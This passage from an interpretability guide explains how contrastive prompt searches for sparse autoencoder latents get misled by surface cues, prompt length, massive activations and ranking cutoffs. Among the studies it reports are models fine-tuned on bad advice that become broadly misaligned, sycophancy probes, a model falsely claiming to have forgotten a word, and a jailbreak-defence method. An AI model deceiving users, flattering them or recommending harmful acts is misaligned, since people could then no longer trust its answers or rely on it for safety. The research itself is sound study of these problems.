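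In that same configuration, inserting tokens raised the candidates' mean activation from 417 to 550, close to the 558 they reached on real reasoning text. But the median rose only from 26 to 69, less than half the 144 on reasoning text, so comparing the means alone understates the remaining difference.

Ma and colleagues took the inserted tokens from each latent's own activations instead of a fixed list of reasoning words. This makes the test more sensitive, since the cue may not be a word like "therefore". In *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026), which compares a model's answers with and without explicit reasoning, reasoning words made up only 2.9% to 6.9% of the tokens that activated the top 20 latents, while numbers made up as much as 17%.

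Lin, Sondhi and Qi (2026), in *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality*, repeated the injection test on the DeepSeek-trained Llama model and compared it with a measure that uses no inserted text. They used gradients to estimate how much each earlier token influenced a latent's activation, then calculated how widely that influence was spread. In pairs of one context-dependent and one token-driven latent, the context-dependent one had the wider spread 73% to 84% of the time, depending on the layer and dictionary. The injection test therefore seems to separate latents that respond to a few tokens from those that draw on more of the text.

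### Counterexamples and paraphrases

A latent that does not activate on a few inserted words may still activate on a longer pattern, such as a style of explanation. Ma and colleagues therefore took up to 20 context-dependent latents from each main configuration, 248 in total, and had another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, look for counterexamples. Gemini proposed a pattern that each latent might be detecting, based on the tokens and texts that activated it most. It then wrote texts that had the pattern but no reasoning, and paraphrased the latent's top reasoning texts to keep their meaning but change their form.

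Gemini wrote five texts without reasoning and five paraphrases per round, for up to ten rounds. A text without reasoning counted as a counterexample if the latent's activation exceeded half its maximum on the reasoning texts, and a paraphrase counted if the activation fell below 5% of that maximum. Gemini stopped early once it had three counterexamples of each kind. After the last round, it classified the latent using all the evidence.

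None of the 248 latents met the criteria for a genuine reasoning latent, and Gemini classified 236 of them as confounds with high confidence. Another 126 tests in the other eight configurations also found none.

The paper documents one configuration in detail, and some of its examples are convincing. One latent in Gemma 3 4B detected the opening "First, I need to". It fired whether the writer went on to plan an answer or to core an apple. Another latent fired on a solution in which the writer says "I should divide" some bananas among friends, but it barely fired on a paraphrase that did the same division without the first person.

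Other examples are more doubtful. One of the supposedly non-reasoning texts for the banana latent describes someone assembling a bookshelf, who works out which board goes at the bottom by looking for pre-drilled holes. This is a simple inference from evidence, which many people would call reasoning. Some paraphrases also removed content along with the original wording. For a latent that fired on plans for answering a question about AI ethics, one paraphrase was a single statement about biased training data, with no planning. If the latent doesn't fire on such a text, that is little evidence about whether it tracks reasoning.

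Lin and colleagues added a control to their paraphrase test. They measured how much of its original activation a latent kept when they reworded the text, and subtracted how much it kept when they shuffled the tokens. A latent that responds to individual words should keep more activation on the shuffled text, which still contains all of them, than on the reworded text. The median score rose steadily from the token-driven class to the context-dependent class. As a group, the context-dependent latents were thus more robust to rewording, a difference of degree that a pass-or-fail test can't show.

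### The steering test

Ma and colleagues also tested whether strengthening a candidate changes how well the model reasons. They took the top three latents from one layer of Gemma 3 12B and added each one's direction to the model's activations, at twice the latent's maximum activation. They measured accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics contest, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

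| Latent steered | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 37.9% |
| 1053 | 20.0% | 13.6% |
| 0 | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| 578 | 26.7% | 33.3% |

No latent improved either score. The fall from 37.9% to 13.6% is large, although the paper's abstract describes the changes as minimal. The fall on AIME 2024 from 26.7% to 20.0% amounts to two answers, since the test has only 30 problems. Adding such a large vector may also harm the model in ways unrelated to reasoning, so the falls are weak evidence about what the latents represent. Higher scores would also have been ambiguous, because a latent for "wait" could make the model write the word more often, and the word might then lead the model to check its work.

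### Why a sparsity penalty can favor a cue

Ma and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect cue latents. They model the activation vector on reasoning text as

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

The first part is a cue, which always points in direction $v_1$ with strength $a$. The second part, $g$, is the content of the reasoning, which varies from text to text. Its coordinates along $k-1$ other directions are independent normal variables with mean zero and variance $1/(k-1)$, so $g$ has an average squared length of one.

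The dictionary contains exactly these $k$ directions, each at right angles to the others and of length one. It could therefore rebuild $h$ perfectly if there were no penalty. The sparse code is the set of coefficients $z_i$ that minimises

$$\Big\lVert h - \sum_{i=1}^{k} z_i v_i \Big\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{k} |z_i|$$

Because the directions are at right angles, each coefficient can be worked out separately. If $x_i$ is the coordinate of $h$ along direction $i$, the best coefficient minimises $(x_i - z_i)^2 + \lambda |z_i|$. For positive $z_i$, setting the derivative to zero gives $z_i = x_i - \lambda/2$. Negative values work the same way, and any coordinate smaller than $\lambda/2$ in size becomes zero:

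$$z_i = \mathrm{sign}(x_i)\,\max\!\left(|x_i| - \tfrac{\lambda}{2},\; 0\right)$$

The cue pays this cost once and keeps a coefficient of $a - \lambda/2$. The varied content pays it in every direction. Its energy, meaning the sum of its squared coefficients, obeys the bound

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=2}^{k} z_i^2\right] \le b^2\,\frac{2\phi(u)}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

where $\phi$ is the standard normal density. For a fixed penalty and a fixed amount of content, the bound falls exponentially as the number of directions grows.

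For example, if $a = b = 1$, $\lambda = 0.5$, and the content is spread over 100 directions, the cue and the content start with equal energy on average. The penalty reduces each coordinate's magnitude by 0.25, so the cue's coefficient falls to 0.75. Each content coordinate has a standard deviation of only 0.1, so it becomes zero unless it is more than 2.5 standard deviations from zero. With $u = 2.5$, the bound on the content's remaining energy is $2 \times 0.0175 / 2.5$, or about 1.4% of the original. The exact formula in the paper's proof gives about 0.24%. If the same content were spread over only four directions, about 42% of its energy would remain.

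A similar result holds for TopK SAEs. In the 100-direction example, each kept value holds at most about 13% of the content's energy on average, so a code needs many active latents to represent most of it.

The model is highly idealised, and the paper presents it as motivation for the experiments. The model describes the best sparse code for a given dictionary, while a real SAE learns its dictionary and computes its code in a single encoder step. Real directions overlap, and a real dictionary can devote a latent to a combination that occurs often. The model also allows negative coefficients, while latent activations can't be negative.

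The theorem's most important assumption is that reasoning has no stable direction. If every piece of reasoning also added the same vector to the activations, the penalty would keep that vector as readily as the cue's. The theorem therefore explains why the penalty favors cues over reasoning if reasoning has no stable direction, but only experiments can show whether this assumption holds.

### Format and completeness

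Surface differences can remain even when both sets contain reasoning about similar problems. Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) compared good reasoning with bad in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*. They took 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward answers from reinforcement learning, in which a model receives a numerical reward for each answer it writes. They trained an SAE with 16,384 latents on Llama 3.1 8B's activations on these answers.

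They measured separation by the silhouette score, which compares how close each text is to its own group and to the other group. It is near 1 for two tight, distant groups and near 0 for groups that overlap completely. Across all latents the score was 0.005. When they kept only the latents that individually separated the groups and projected those onto a plane, the score rose to 0.79. A high score was to be expected, because they had selected these latents for separating the same texts.

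The texts also differed in length and format. The median high-reward text had 1,211 words, compared with 453 for the low-reward texts. Of the high-reward texts, 99% had a boxed final answer and 100% properly closed the reasoning section, compared with 69% and 83% of the low-reward texts. A latent that fired exactly when a text had a boxed answer would have an AUC of 0.65, above the minimum of 0.6 that Ma and colleagues required of their candidates.

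Nagilla and colleagues then tried to separate the groups without using activations. A classifier given only the words of the texts reached an AUC of about 0.83 in cross-validation and 0.75 on held-out texts. A classifier given only three structural features (length, a closed reasoning section and a boxed answer) reached 0.70 ± 0.20. They conclude that the separation mostly reflects whether a solution is complete, not how good its reasoning is.

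Their evidence that a surface confound exists is clearer than their evidence that the confound is completeness. When they removed the digits and the words related to answer format, the text classifier still reached 0.83, so much of the difference must be in other vocabulary. Some of that vocabulary may reflect better reasoning, because a text classifier can't distinguish words used out of superficial habit from words used because the argument is sound.

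The researchers also tried a generic SAE that others had trained on ordinary text from the same model, but it did not separate the groups. No latent met the selection threshold, and even the 50 latents that differed most between the groups gave a silhouette score of only 0.02. The score of 0.79 therefore depended on training an SAE on these particular texts. It is unclear whether the reward filtering mattered, since an SAE trained on unfiltered answers to the same problems might have done as well.

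Position in the prompt can also be a confound. Lin and colleagues examined a published method for defending models against jailbreaks, prompts that try to get a model to comply with harmful requests. The method compares plain harmful requests with the same requests inside a longer wrapper text, and selects the latents whose activations differ most on the words of the request. The request is worded identically in both sets, but only the plain version starts at the first token of the prompt. Of the 25 latents the method selected, 21 fired almost exclusively at the first position.

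Steering with the 21 positional latents nevertheless raised the model's rate of resisting held-out jailbreaks from 51% to 91%. Steering with the other four left the rate at 50%, while a random direction as strong as the positional one gave 63%. Success at steering therefore does not show that a latent recognises harmful intent. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) makes the more general point that a latent can be useful in a classifier or for control without revealing what the original model computes.

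### Text classifiers as a baseline

A searcher can run the reward study's text classifier as a quick check before looking at any latent. The usual version is called TF-IDF. As *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) explains, each prompt becomes a list of word frequencies, with less weight on words that occur in most prompts. A logistic regression then learns one weight per word to predict which set a prompt belongs to. The reward study also tested word pairs, short sequences of characters, and prompt length alone. The character sequences worked best, so checking only single words can miss part of a surface difference.

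*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) sets a rule for probes, which are classifiers trained on a model's activations. A probe counts as evidence of information inside the model only if it beats both a text classifier and the strategy of always guessing the more common label. The same rule can apply to a latent. If a classifier can separate two prompt sets by their words alone with an AUC of 0.95, a latent's AUC of 0.90 is no reason to think it tracks more than vocabulary.

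A text classifier baseline can perform almost as well as probes. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) trained probes to detect sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. For Gemma 3 12B, a text classifier reached an AUC of 0.97 on factual questions and 0.91 on opinions, and the probes scored 0.01 to 0.03 higher. For Llama 3.1 8B, the probes scored 0.03 to 0.08 higher than the classifier.

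For other concepts, activations clearly add information. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), an activation-based method reached 0.97 on sentiment, compared with 0.83 for a text classifier, which has trouble with phrases such as "not bad". *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) found that a word-based classifier did significantly worse than a probe when both were trained on synthetic prompts and tested on other datasets. Word patterns in one set of prompts may not carry over to another, so the comparison is more informative when the test prompts are written differently from the training prompts.

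A high score for the text classifier means that cues could explain the ranking, but it does not show which latents respond to them, and the target latent may well be on the list too. The classifier's largest weights then identify words that the searcher can add to the negative prompts. A low score rules out only the cues that the classifier can represent. A simple word count does not capture word order or where in the prompt a phrase appears, and it would have missed the difference in the jailbreak study if it had been given only the words of the request.

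### What the reasoning results leave open

All 248 latents failed partly because the criteria are strict. A latent that responded to deduction but also fired on every "therefore" would fail, even if it were a good guide to deduction in most texts. Ma and colleagues accept that wording can be part of how reasoning is expressed, and that their results do not rule out latents that mix a cue with some aspect of reasoning. A latent that fails does not track reasoning independently of its usual wording, but it may still carry some information about reasoning.

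"Reasoning" is a very broad concept for one latent. It covers planning, deduction, checking and changing course, and a model may represent these separately or spread each of them over many latents. *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) looked for narrower behaviors with an SAE trained on one activation vector per sentence-level step. A language model labelled the steps that involved reflection or backtracking, and the researchers averaged the directions of the latents most specific to reflection. Removing this averaged direction reduced reflection and strengthening it increased reflection, across several tasks and in two models. This suggests that groups of latents can control a reasoning behavior, although a direction that only encouraged phrases typical of self-checking could produce much the same result.

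Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, tested cues more directly. They trained SAEs on activations averaged over passages of 32 to 512 tokens, and compared them with two kinds of SAE trained on single-token activations. For each of five reasoning relations, including backtracking and planning, they chose one latent from each SAE. They then had a language model rewrite the test passages, once to keep the reasoning without its usual cue words and once to keep cue words without the reasoning.

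In passages that backtrack without cue words, the latent from one passage-level SAE detected 66% of cases, while the token-level latents detected under 5%. This supports the finding that ordinary latents for reasoning depend heavily on cues. It also shows that a single latent can detect one kind of reasoning across different wordings, at least if the SAE is trained on longer pieces of text.

The advantage was smaller across all five relations. Wang and colleagues average the share of cue-free passages that a latent detects and the share of cue-only passages that it correctly ignores. A latent that never fired would score 50% on this measure. The ordinary token-level SAE scored 46.6%, and a passage-level design scored 59% to 64%, depending on its settings. The test was harder for the token-level latents because the researchers had looked at what activated them to help choose which words to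 remove or keep.

The prompt sets in the study by Ma and colleagues also limit its conclusions. Solutions to hard math problems differ from general web text in subject, notation and tone, so it is unsurprising that many of the top 100 latents tracked these differences. A 64-token excerpt may also be too short to contain a change of approach, even if the full solution has several. Different latents might have ranked highest with other negative prompts or longer excerpts. The dictionaries had at least 16,384 latents and the tests covered no more than the first 100, so a latent that tracks reasoning better could have ranked too low to be tested.

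## Context shared by the prompts

Besides the concept, every prompt has a topic, a setting, a format and a length. Searchers often keep these the same in both sets and expect the subtraction to remove them. Whether it does depends on how a latent responds to the context and the concept together. In a simple model, the pooled activation of latent $i$ on a prompt is

$$a_i = \alpha_i\,c + \beta_i\,k + \gamma_i\,c\,k$$

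Here $c$ is 1 if the prompt contains the concept and 0 if it doesn't, and $k$ is defined the same way for one piece of context. The latent responds to the concept alone with $\alpha_i$ and to the context alone with $\beta_i$. When both are present, its activation differs from $\alpha_i + \beta_i$ by $\gamma_i$.

If every prompt has the context, the difference score is $\alpha_i + \gamma_i$. $\beta_i$ cancels, so a latent that responds only to the context scores zero, however strongly it fires. If only the positive prompts have the context, the score is $\alpha_i + \beta_i + \gamma_i$, and latents for the context can score as high as latents for the target.

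Cancellation can also remove the target latent. Some contexts evoke the concept by themselves, so the latent fires about as strongly on the context alone as on the context and concept together. Then $\alpha_i + \gamma_i$ is close to zero, and so is the score.

### A topic that both sets raise

Suppose a researcher wants to find a latent for the topic of honesty. In the positive prompts, an employee tells a manager the truth about a missed deadline, and in the negative prompts the employee lies about it. The table also shows how the same latents would score against prompts about gardening.

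| Latent (illustration, invented numbers) | Mean on truth-telling | Mean on lying | Mean on gardening | Score against lying | Score against gardening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty as a topic (target) | 7.0 | 6.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 6.9 |
| Office life | 9.0 | 9.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 8.8 |
| Admitting a mistake | 3.0 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 2.2 | 3.0 |

Neither set of negatives ranks the target first. When the negatives are about lying, the office latent cancels, but the target nearly cancels too, because a story about a lie is also about honesty. The target scores well against negatives about gardening, but the office latent scores higher. The target's score of 0.2 in the lying contrast would be correct if the searcher wanted a latent that separates true statements from lies, since this latent doesn't separate them.

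Templeton and colleagues found a latent for openness and honesty in Claude 3 Sonnet. They told the model to forget a word, which it can't do, and it claimed to have forgotten. Holding the latent active was enough to make the model answer accurately. A search that contrasted truthful prompts with deceitful ones could easily have missed this latent.

Another of their searches probably did remove a relevant latent. They asked the model questions about itself and kept the latents that fired most strongly, except those that also fired on a similarly formatted question about the weather. The remaining latents were about robots, destructive AI, consciousness, emotions, entrapment and ghosts. They also describe a latent for dialogue and assistants that fires especially reliably on prompts in the chat format. When they set it to minus twice its maximum, the model dropped its assistant persona and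 answered more like a human. The weather question was in the chat format too, so the filter would presumably have excluded this latent, although it may well be more relevant to the model's self-image than a latent for ghosts.

Some methods exclude latents for shared context by design. *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026), which steers models that control robots, includes a baseline that compares latent activations between successful and failed episodes. It filters out latents that fire similarly in both classes because they carry no contrastive signal. This filter would also remove a latent for the task the robot is attempting, since that latent would fire similarly whether the attempt succeeds or fails.

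Eshraghi and colleagues compare texts that show a behavior with a negative set of unrelated, neutral texts, and build a steering direction from the latents with the highest difference scores. If the behavior texts share a setting that the neutral texts lack, the direction can include that setting along with the behavior.

### Latents that fire on almost any prompt

A latent that responds to nearly all text should cancel out when the two averages are subtracted, but those averages are rarely identical. Suppose such a latent fires at strength 20 on 42% of tokens in the positive prompts and 40% in the negative ones. Under mean pooling it scores 8.4 − 8.0 = 0.4, the same as the target in the earlier pooling example, which fires only on positive prompts. A few dozen such latents with slightly larger differences would rank above the target and push it off a short list.

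Researchers call such latents dense, a term that Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) use in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* for latents active on more than 10% of tokens. To test whether dense latents are an accident of training, they took an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, removed the directions of its dense latents from the model's activations, and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents, dense latents still appeared. Longer training didn't reduce the number of dense latents. A searcher should therefore expect them in any dictionary for such a model.

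Many dense latents track properties that can easily differ between two prompt sets. Sun and colleagues found latents for a token's distance from the start of the text, paragraph or sentence, for parts of speech, and for how uncertain the model's next-token prediction is. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports a similar pattern in GPT-2 small, an early language model. The densest latents in that model were always the same, however the researchers trained the SAE. One, active on about 40% of tokens, fired increasingly towards the end of the text, and another, active on about 35%, fired more towards the beginning.

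Dense latents that Sun and colleagues call context-binding could mislead a searcher more seriously. They fire on long stretches of text and appear to track the current subject. They often come in pairs with opposite directions, and the active one switches when the subject changes. The two members of one pair seemed to track facts about a casino and the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare and a press conference in another.

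The researchers tested this by steering with such pairs and asking a language model which member's examples the new text resembled. For the pairs that steered most reliably, the model judged the answer unclear in only 2% to 5% of cases when the examples came from the same text, but in 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. The researchers can't rule out that these latents have a general meaning that is hard to put into words. If the latents do bind to local topics, a search whose positive prompts all tell much the same story could rank one highly, and the latent's examples from those prompts would look convincing. Testing the latent on new prompts with a different story would reveal the mistake.

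The same problem was extreme for images. Templeton and colleagues had trained their SAEs on text alone, but many latents also fired on pictures, and some fired strongly on almost any picture. The researchers removed these by excluding every latent that was active on a photograph of Taylor Swift. The top latents for a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge were then the bridge latent, two for places and phone numbers in San Francisco, and one for landmarks and nature trails. Excluding latents this way removed those that respond to pictures in general, but it could not remove those for San Francisco, which was only in the bridge picture.

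A searcher can also exclude dense latents, as Ferrando and colleagues did by removing those that activate on more than 2% of random tokens. This works for rare concepts, such as a particular bridge, but it might exclude the target latent when the concept is common, such as a grammatical category.

### Prompt length and the first token

Some latents fire strongly on the first token of a text, whatever that token is. Every prompt has exactly one first token, so these activations should cancel when the average for one set of prompts is subtracted from the average for the other. Mean pooling divides each first-token activation by the number of tokens in its prompt, so with mean pooling they cancel only if the average of 1/length is the same for both sets.

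Suppose a latent fires at 400 on the first token and nowhere else. If the positive prompts have 20 tokens and the negative prompts have 25, its means are 400/20 = 20 and 400/25 = 16. Its score is 4, ten times that of a target latent scoring 0.4. In general, a latent with activation $A$ on the first token only has the score

$$\Delta_i = A\left(\overline{1/L^+} - \overline{1/L^-}\right)$$

where the bars denote averages over the prompts and $L^+$ and $L^-$ are the lengths of the positive and negative prompts. With 20-token positives, the negatives would have to average less than about 20.4 tokens to keep this latent below the target. Equal average lengths aren't sufficient either, because the formula averages $1/L$ and not $L$. If half the positives have 10 tokens and half have 30, while all negatives have 20, both sets average 20 tokens. The latent's mean is still 26.7 on the positives and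 20 on the negatives, and it scores 6.7.

These numbers are invented, and the size of the problem varies by model. The first-token latent in GPT-2 small usually reaches 14.6 to 14.8 on the first token, according to *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. At lengths of 20 and 25, that would add only about 0.15 to its score. But in Gemma 3 12B, the activations that Ma and colleagues measured often ran into the hundreds. The GPT-2 latent is also dense. It is active on about 30% of tokens, mostly at low values that the researchers could not interpret, so a rule that a latent must fire *only* on the first token would miss it.

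Maximum pooling removes a latent that fires only on the first token, because its peak activation is the same in every prompt, but it keeps latents that fire at late positions, which reach higher values in longer prompts.

Position can also coincide with the concept itself. Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026), in *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, selected groups of latents for each part of speech from a large collection of annotated text, then checked the groups on simple sentences such as "I see the dog" and "There is a dog". Nearly all of these sentences began with a pronoun, and some latents that seemed to respond to the pronoun were responding to the first position. When the researchers added a prefix such as "1.", the activations moved to the prefix. The large collection had pronouns in many positions, so the ambiguity came from the short templates, which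 are also a common format for search prompts.

### Massive activations

In many models, a few tokens have activation vectors far longer than all the others because a handful of their coordinates take enormous values. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) investigates why these massive activations occur almost exclusively on first tokens and on delimiters, such as periods and newlines. The first token can attend only to itself, and delimiters attend mostly to themselves regardless of the text before them, so the model's early layers process both in much the same way. Two prompt sets of equal length can therefore differ in their number of massive activations, for instance because one has shorter sentences.

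*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) shows how this affects a dictionary. Delisle and Tan rank latents by ablation damage rather than activation difference. Ablation damage is how much worse the model predicts text when they set one latent to zero in the SAE's reconstruction.

In the middle layers of the ten models studied, 70% to 99.9% of the variance in activations lay along one direction, mainly because of massive activations. A TopK SAE can rebuild that direction from many combinations of latents, because it limits how many latents are active but not how strongly they fire. Different training runs learn different combinations. The latents involved made up about 1% of those in use, but they filled the top of the ranking in the most affected models. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 most damaging latents had no close match in an SAE trained from another random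 start, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random.

The ranking result does not apply to the difference score. Removing one of these latents does damage mainly because the latents' directions also have other components, which cancel only while the whole group is active. Computing a difference score doesn't remove any latents, and a latent that responds equally to the same number of first tokens and periods on both sides scores zero.

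A second dictionary would also contain latents of this kind, though a search there would find different ones. They can enter a mean-pooled ranking whenever the sets differ in length or punctuation. They also leave fewer active latents for everything else. In three of the models, the SAE used about 63 of its 64 active latents on this one direction at tokens with massive activations. A search that reads only the last token of each prompt may therefore miss the target latent when that token is a period, because the other latents have used up the limit.

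One of Delisle and Tan's experiments comes closer to a search by prompt sets. For four text classification tasks, they averaged activations over tokens, picked the 20 latents with the highest mutual information with the label, and trained a classifier on them. They compared ordinary SAEs with SAEs trained after removing the dominant direction. Averaged over the tasks, accuracy differed by less than one percentage point in every model, so massive activations did little harm to this kind of selection. But mutual information ignores the scale of activations, so the result is weak evidence about raw activation differences.

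A common precaution is to leave out the first token. Delisle and Tan measured how much of the variance still lay along the dominant direction afterwards.

| Model | All tokens | Without the first token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.6% | 2.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no start-of-text marker | 98.2% | 91.3% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 99.9% | 99.7% |

The precaution works for GPT-2, and for Llama if the tokenizer adds its usual marker at the start. It does almost nothing for Pythia or Qwen, where other tokens also have massive activations. Leaving out tokens with unusually long vectors is a more general method. In Qwen3 8B, dropping every token whose vector was more than five times the median length removed only 0.8% of tokens and reduced the dominant direction's share at one early layer from 99.7% to 2.9%.

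A searcher can instead drop latents whose directions align with the dominant direction. Delisle and Tan's threshold excluded 0.7% to 3.9% of the latents in use. In the nine models for which they report it, 77.5% to 96% of the 50 most damaging remaining latents had a match in another training run.

### Context that silences a latent

A target latent can also score zero because it fires in neither set. In the model at the start of this section, this happens when the latent responds to the concept alone with $\alpha_i$ but some context cancels the response, so that $\gamma_i = -\alpha_i$. The score is zero whether the latent fires equally in both sets or in neither, so the two means are worth checking as well as their difference.

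One known cause is feature absorption, in which a general latent doesn't fire on some inputs it should detect, and a more specific latent fires in its place. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found it using the first letters of words, which they could check exactly. In a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, one latent seemed to detect words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81 (1 means no misses and no false alarms). It did not fire on "short", a word the model can spell, but a latent for that specific word did.

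The researchers then tested whether the "short" latent had taken over the general latent's role. Its direction aligned with the "starts with S" direction only about a fifth as well as the general latent's did, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount. Removing it greatly weakened the model's preference for the correct letter. After they took the "starts with S" component out of its direction, removing the latent no longer had a significant effect.

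This arrangement lowers the sparsity penalty. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" correspond to orthogonal unit vectors, and both are present at strength one whenever the word is "short". Two separate latents would reconstruct the activation perfectly at a penalty of $2\lambda$, but a single latent pointing along the sum of the vectors would do so at a penalty of $\sqrt{2}\,\lambda$, or about $1.41\lambda$. The SAE can therefore lower its loss by switching off the general latent on "short".

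Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with artificial data made from four known directions. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently. But when one occurred only alongside a second, more general direction, the latent for the general direction stopped firing whenever both were present. They also found absorption in every SAE they tested on real language models, including hundreds of public SAEs.

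A search can miss its target latent when the positive prompts are all alike. If a searcher looked for the "starts with S" latent with positives built around "short" and negatives built around "long", the latent for "short" would score highly and the target would score zero. The same could happen with deception if every positive prompt described a poker bluff and the dictionary had a latent for poker bluffs, though this is an extrapolation because the measurements on language models cover only first letters. The risk seems higher in dictionaries with fewer active latents per token, because their first-letter latents gave fewer false alarms but missed more of the words they should have detected.

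Adding adjectives before a noun can also make latents inactive. *Beyond a Bag of Features* compares the latents active on a noun in a plain sentence, such as "This is a shovel", with those active on the same noun after one to five adjectives, such as "yellow". Across 200 such series, typically 20% to 60% of the noun's original latents became inactive, so the adjectives did not simply add latents for properties like color to those already active. The share that became inactive rose with the number of adjectives, and often with depth in the model.

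Most of the lost latents did not seem to be suppressed. In the middle layers, about 60% of them had been active at an earlier layer, usually on the noun itself. Of these, about 80% had a value close to zero on the noun just before the encoder applied its cutoff, and few had a strongly negative one. Absorption by more specific latents, such as one for yellow shovels, may not explain the losses, because SAEs designed to reduce absorption showed much the same losses. Overlap between latent directions is also unlikely to explain them alone, according to the paper, so their cause remains largely unknown. In TopK SAEs, latents can also be lost because any newly active latent must displace another.

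The study counts weak and strong activations equally, so its percentages don't measure how much of a difference score would disappear. They do show that a latent's activity on a short, plain prompt poorly predicts its activity on a detailed one. If the positive prompts are detailed and the negative prompts are plain, the target latent may even get a negative score, because the added detail turns it off only in the positive prompts.

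### Good and bad medical advice

A May 2025 comparison of fine-tuned models shows how hard it can be to decide which shared context to subtract. Models fine-tuned on a narrow kind of harmful data, such as bad medical advice, sometimes behave badly in unrelated conversations. To find latents behind this change, researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on bad medical advice. They ran each original model and its fine-tuned version on the same medical questions and recorded the activations just before the answer began.

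This comparison is between two models instead of two prompt sets, and its score is related to the difference score. The researchers subtracted the original model's mean activation vector from the fine-tuned model's, then ranked the 131,072 latents by how closely their directions matched the result. They used a language model's labels and relevance ratings, along with the effects of steering, to pick ten latents that seemed relevant to misalignment from the top 200 in each model. These included latents for an evil persona, psychological manipulation and cruelty. Removing the ten made misaligned answers considerably less frequent but didn't eliminate them.

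As a control, the researchers also fine-tuned the models on good medical advice. The ten latents strengthened more after bad advice than after good advice, but the increase after good advice was larger than the researchers expected. The difference may be somewhat exaggerated, because they chose the latents from those that best matched the shift caused by bad advice.

One tentative explanation is that the original chat models strongly suppress these latents and any fine-tuning weakens the suppression. Another is that narrow fine-tuning makes a model generally less capable, including at staying in the role of an assistant. The sets of top latents stayed fairly stable when the researchers repeated the fine-tuning with three random seeds, so chance in a single training run is unlikely to explain which latents were selected.

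Training on good advice has the same subject and format as training on bad advice and is a similar kind of training, but using it as the control also subtracts any changes that both cause in the latents of interest. If a latent for cruelty rose by 5 after bad advice and by 3 after good advice (invented numbers), its score would be 5 against the original model but only 2 against the control. A latent for incorrect dosages that rose by 3 after bad advice only would then outrank it. Against the original model, the cruelty latent would still outrank the dosage latent, but so might any latent that both kinds of medical fine-tuning strengthened.

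## Ranking cutoffs and the latents below them

Scoring a whole dictionary takes little compute, but someone still has to check the top-ranked latents, so researchers inspect only those above a cutoff. Two latents on either side of the cutoff may have almost the same score, yet only the higher-ranked one can appear in the results.

The cutoff usually depends on how many candidates researchers have the resources to test, because each one needs a reader or a steering experiment. In *Many Are My Names*, a study of how language models represent the characters they play, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) generated 72 steered texts for each latent they tested. They report on 529 latents in three layers, which required at least 38,000 texts. Templeton and colleagues, by contrast, looked at only the top five latents on a prompt when they checked which concepts their dictionaries covered.

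*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, an OpenAI study by Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), went much further down its list, and its results show how much a cutoff can matter. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice about subjects such as health and car maintenance, and the model began to recommend harmful or illegal acts in unrelated conversations. To find the latents behind this change, they first ranked 2.1 million latents by how much their average activation on 44 test prompts had increased after fine-tuning. They then steered with each of the top 1,000, kept the 40 with the strongest effect on misalignment, and tested those at up to 15 strengths.

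The ten latents that most strongly controlled misalignment had ranked 10, 31, 55, 89, 249, 269, 274, 340, 401 and 573 in the first step.

| Cutoff in the first step | How many of the ten it would have kept |
|---|---|
| 20 | 1 |
| 50 | 2 |
| 100 | 4 |
| 250 | 5 |
| 500 | 9 |
| 1,000 | 10 |

The recall of a search is the share of the dictionary's target latents that it would find. If these ten latents are the targets, a cutoff of 100 has a recall of 40%. The true figure could be lower, because nobody steered with the latents below rank 1,000. A high rank was also a poor predictor of effect, since none of the nine latents with the largest increases is among the ten.

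A cutoff of 100 would still have kept the four latents with the strongest effects, one for a toxic persona and three for sarcasm. Some of the lower six have vague labels, such as miscellaneous fiction. But the understatement latent, at rank 249, was the one that models trained on subtly wrong advice tended to activate. It may have ranked so low because Wang and colleagues averaged the ranking over nine models trained on obviously wrong advice.

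Sorting by increase also puts any latent that fine-tuning weakened at the bottom of the list. OpenAI's follow-up post, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, is about latents that counteract the bad behavior. If fine-tuning had weakened such a latent, no cutoff on the original list would have included it.

### One concept, several latents

A target can also rank low because the dictionary has divided its concept among several latents, which researchers call feature splitting. Templeton and colleagues found one latent for San Francisco in a dictionary of 1 million latents, two in one of 4 million, and eleven in one of 34 million. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines splitting as replacing a broad latent with narrower ones that together cover the same inputs and hardly overlap. The sparsity penalty discourages heavy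 overlap because it would activate many latents at once.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that splitting distributes the concept across latents, so there may be no general latent to find. In absorption, by contrast, a general latent still exists but does not activate on some inputs.

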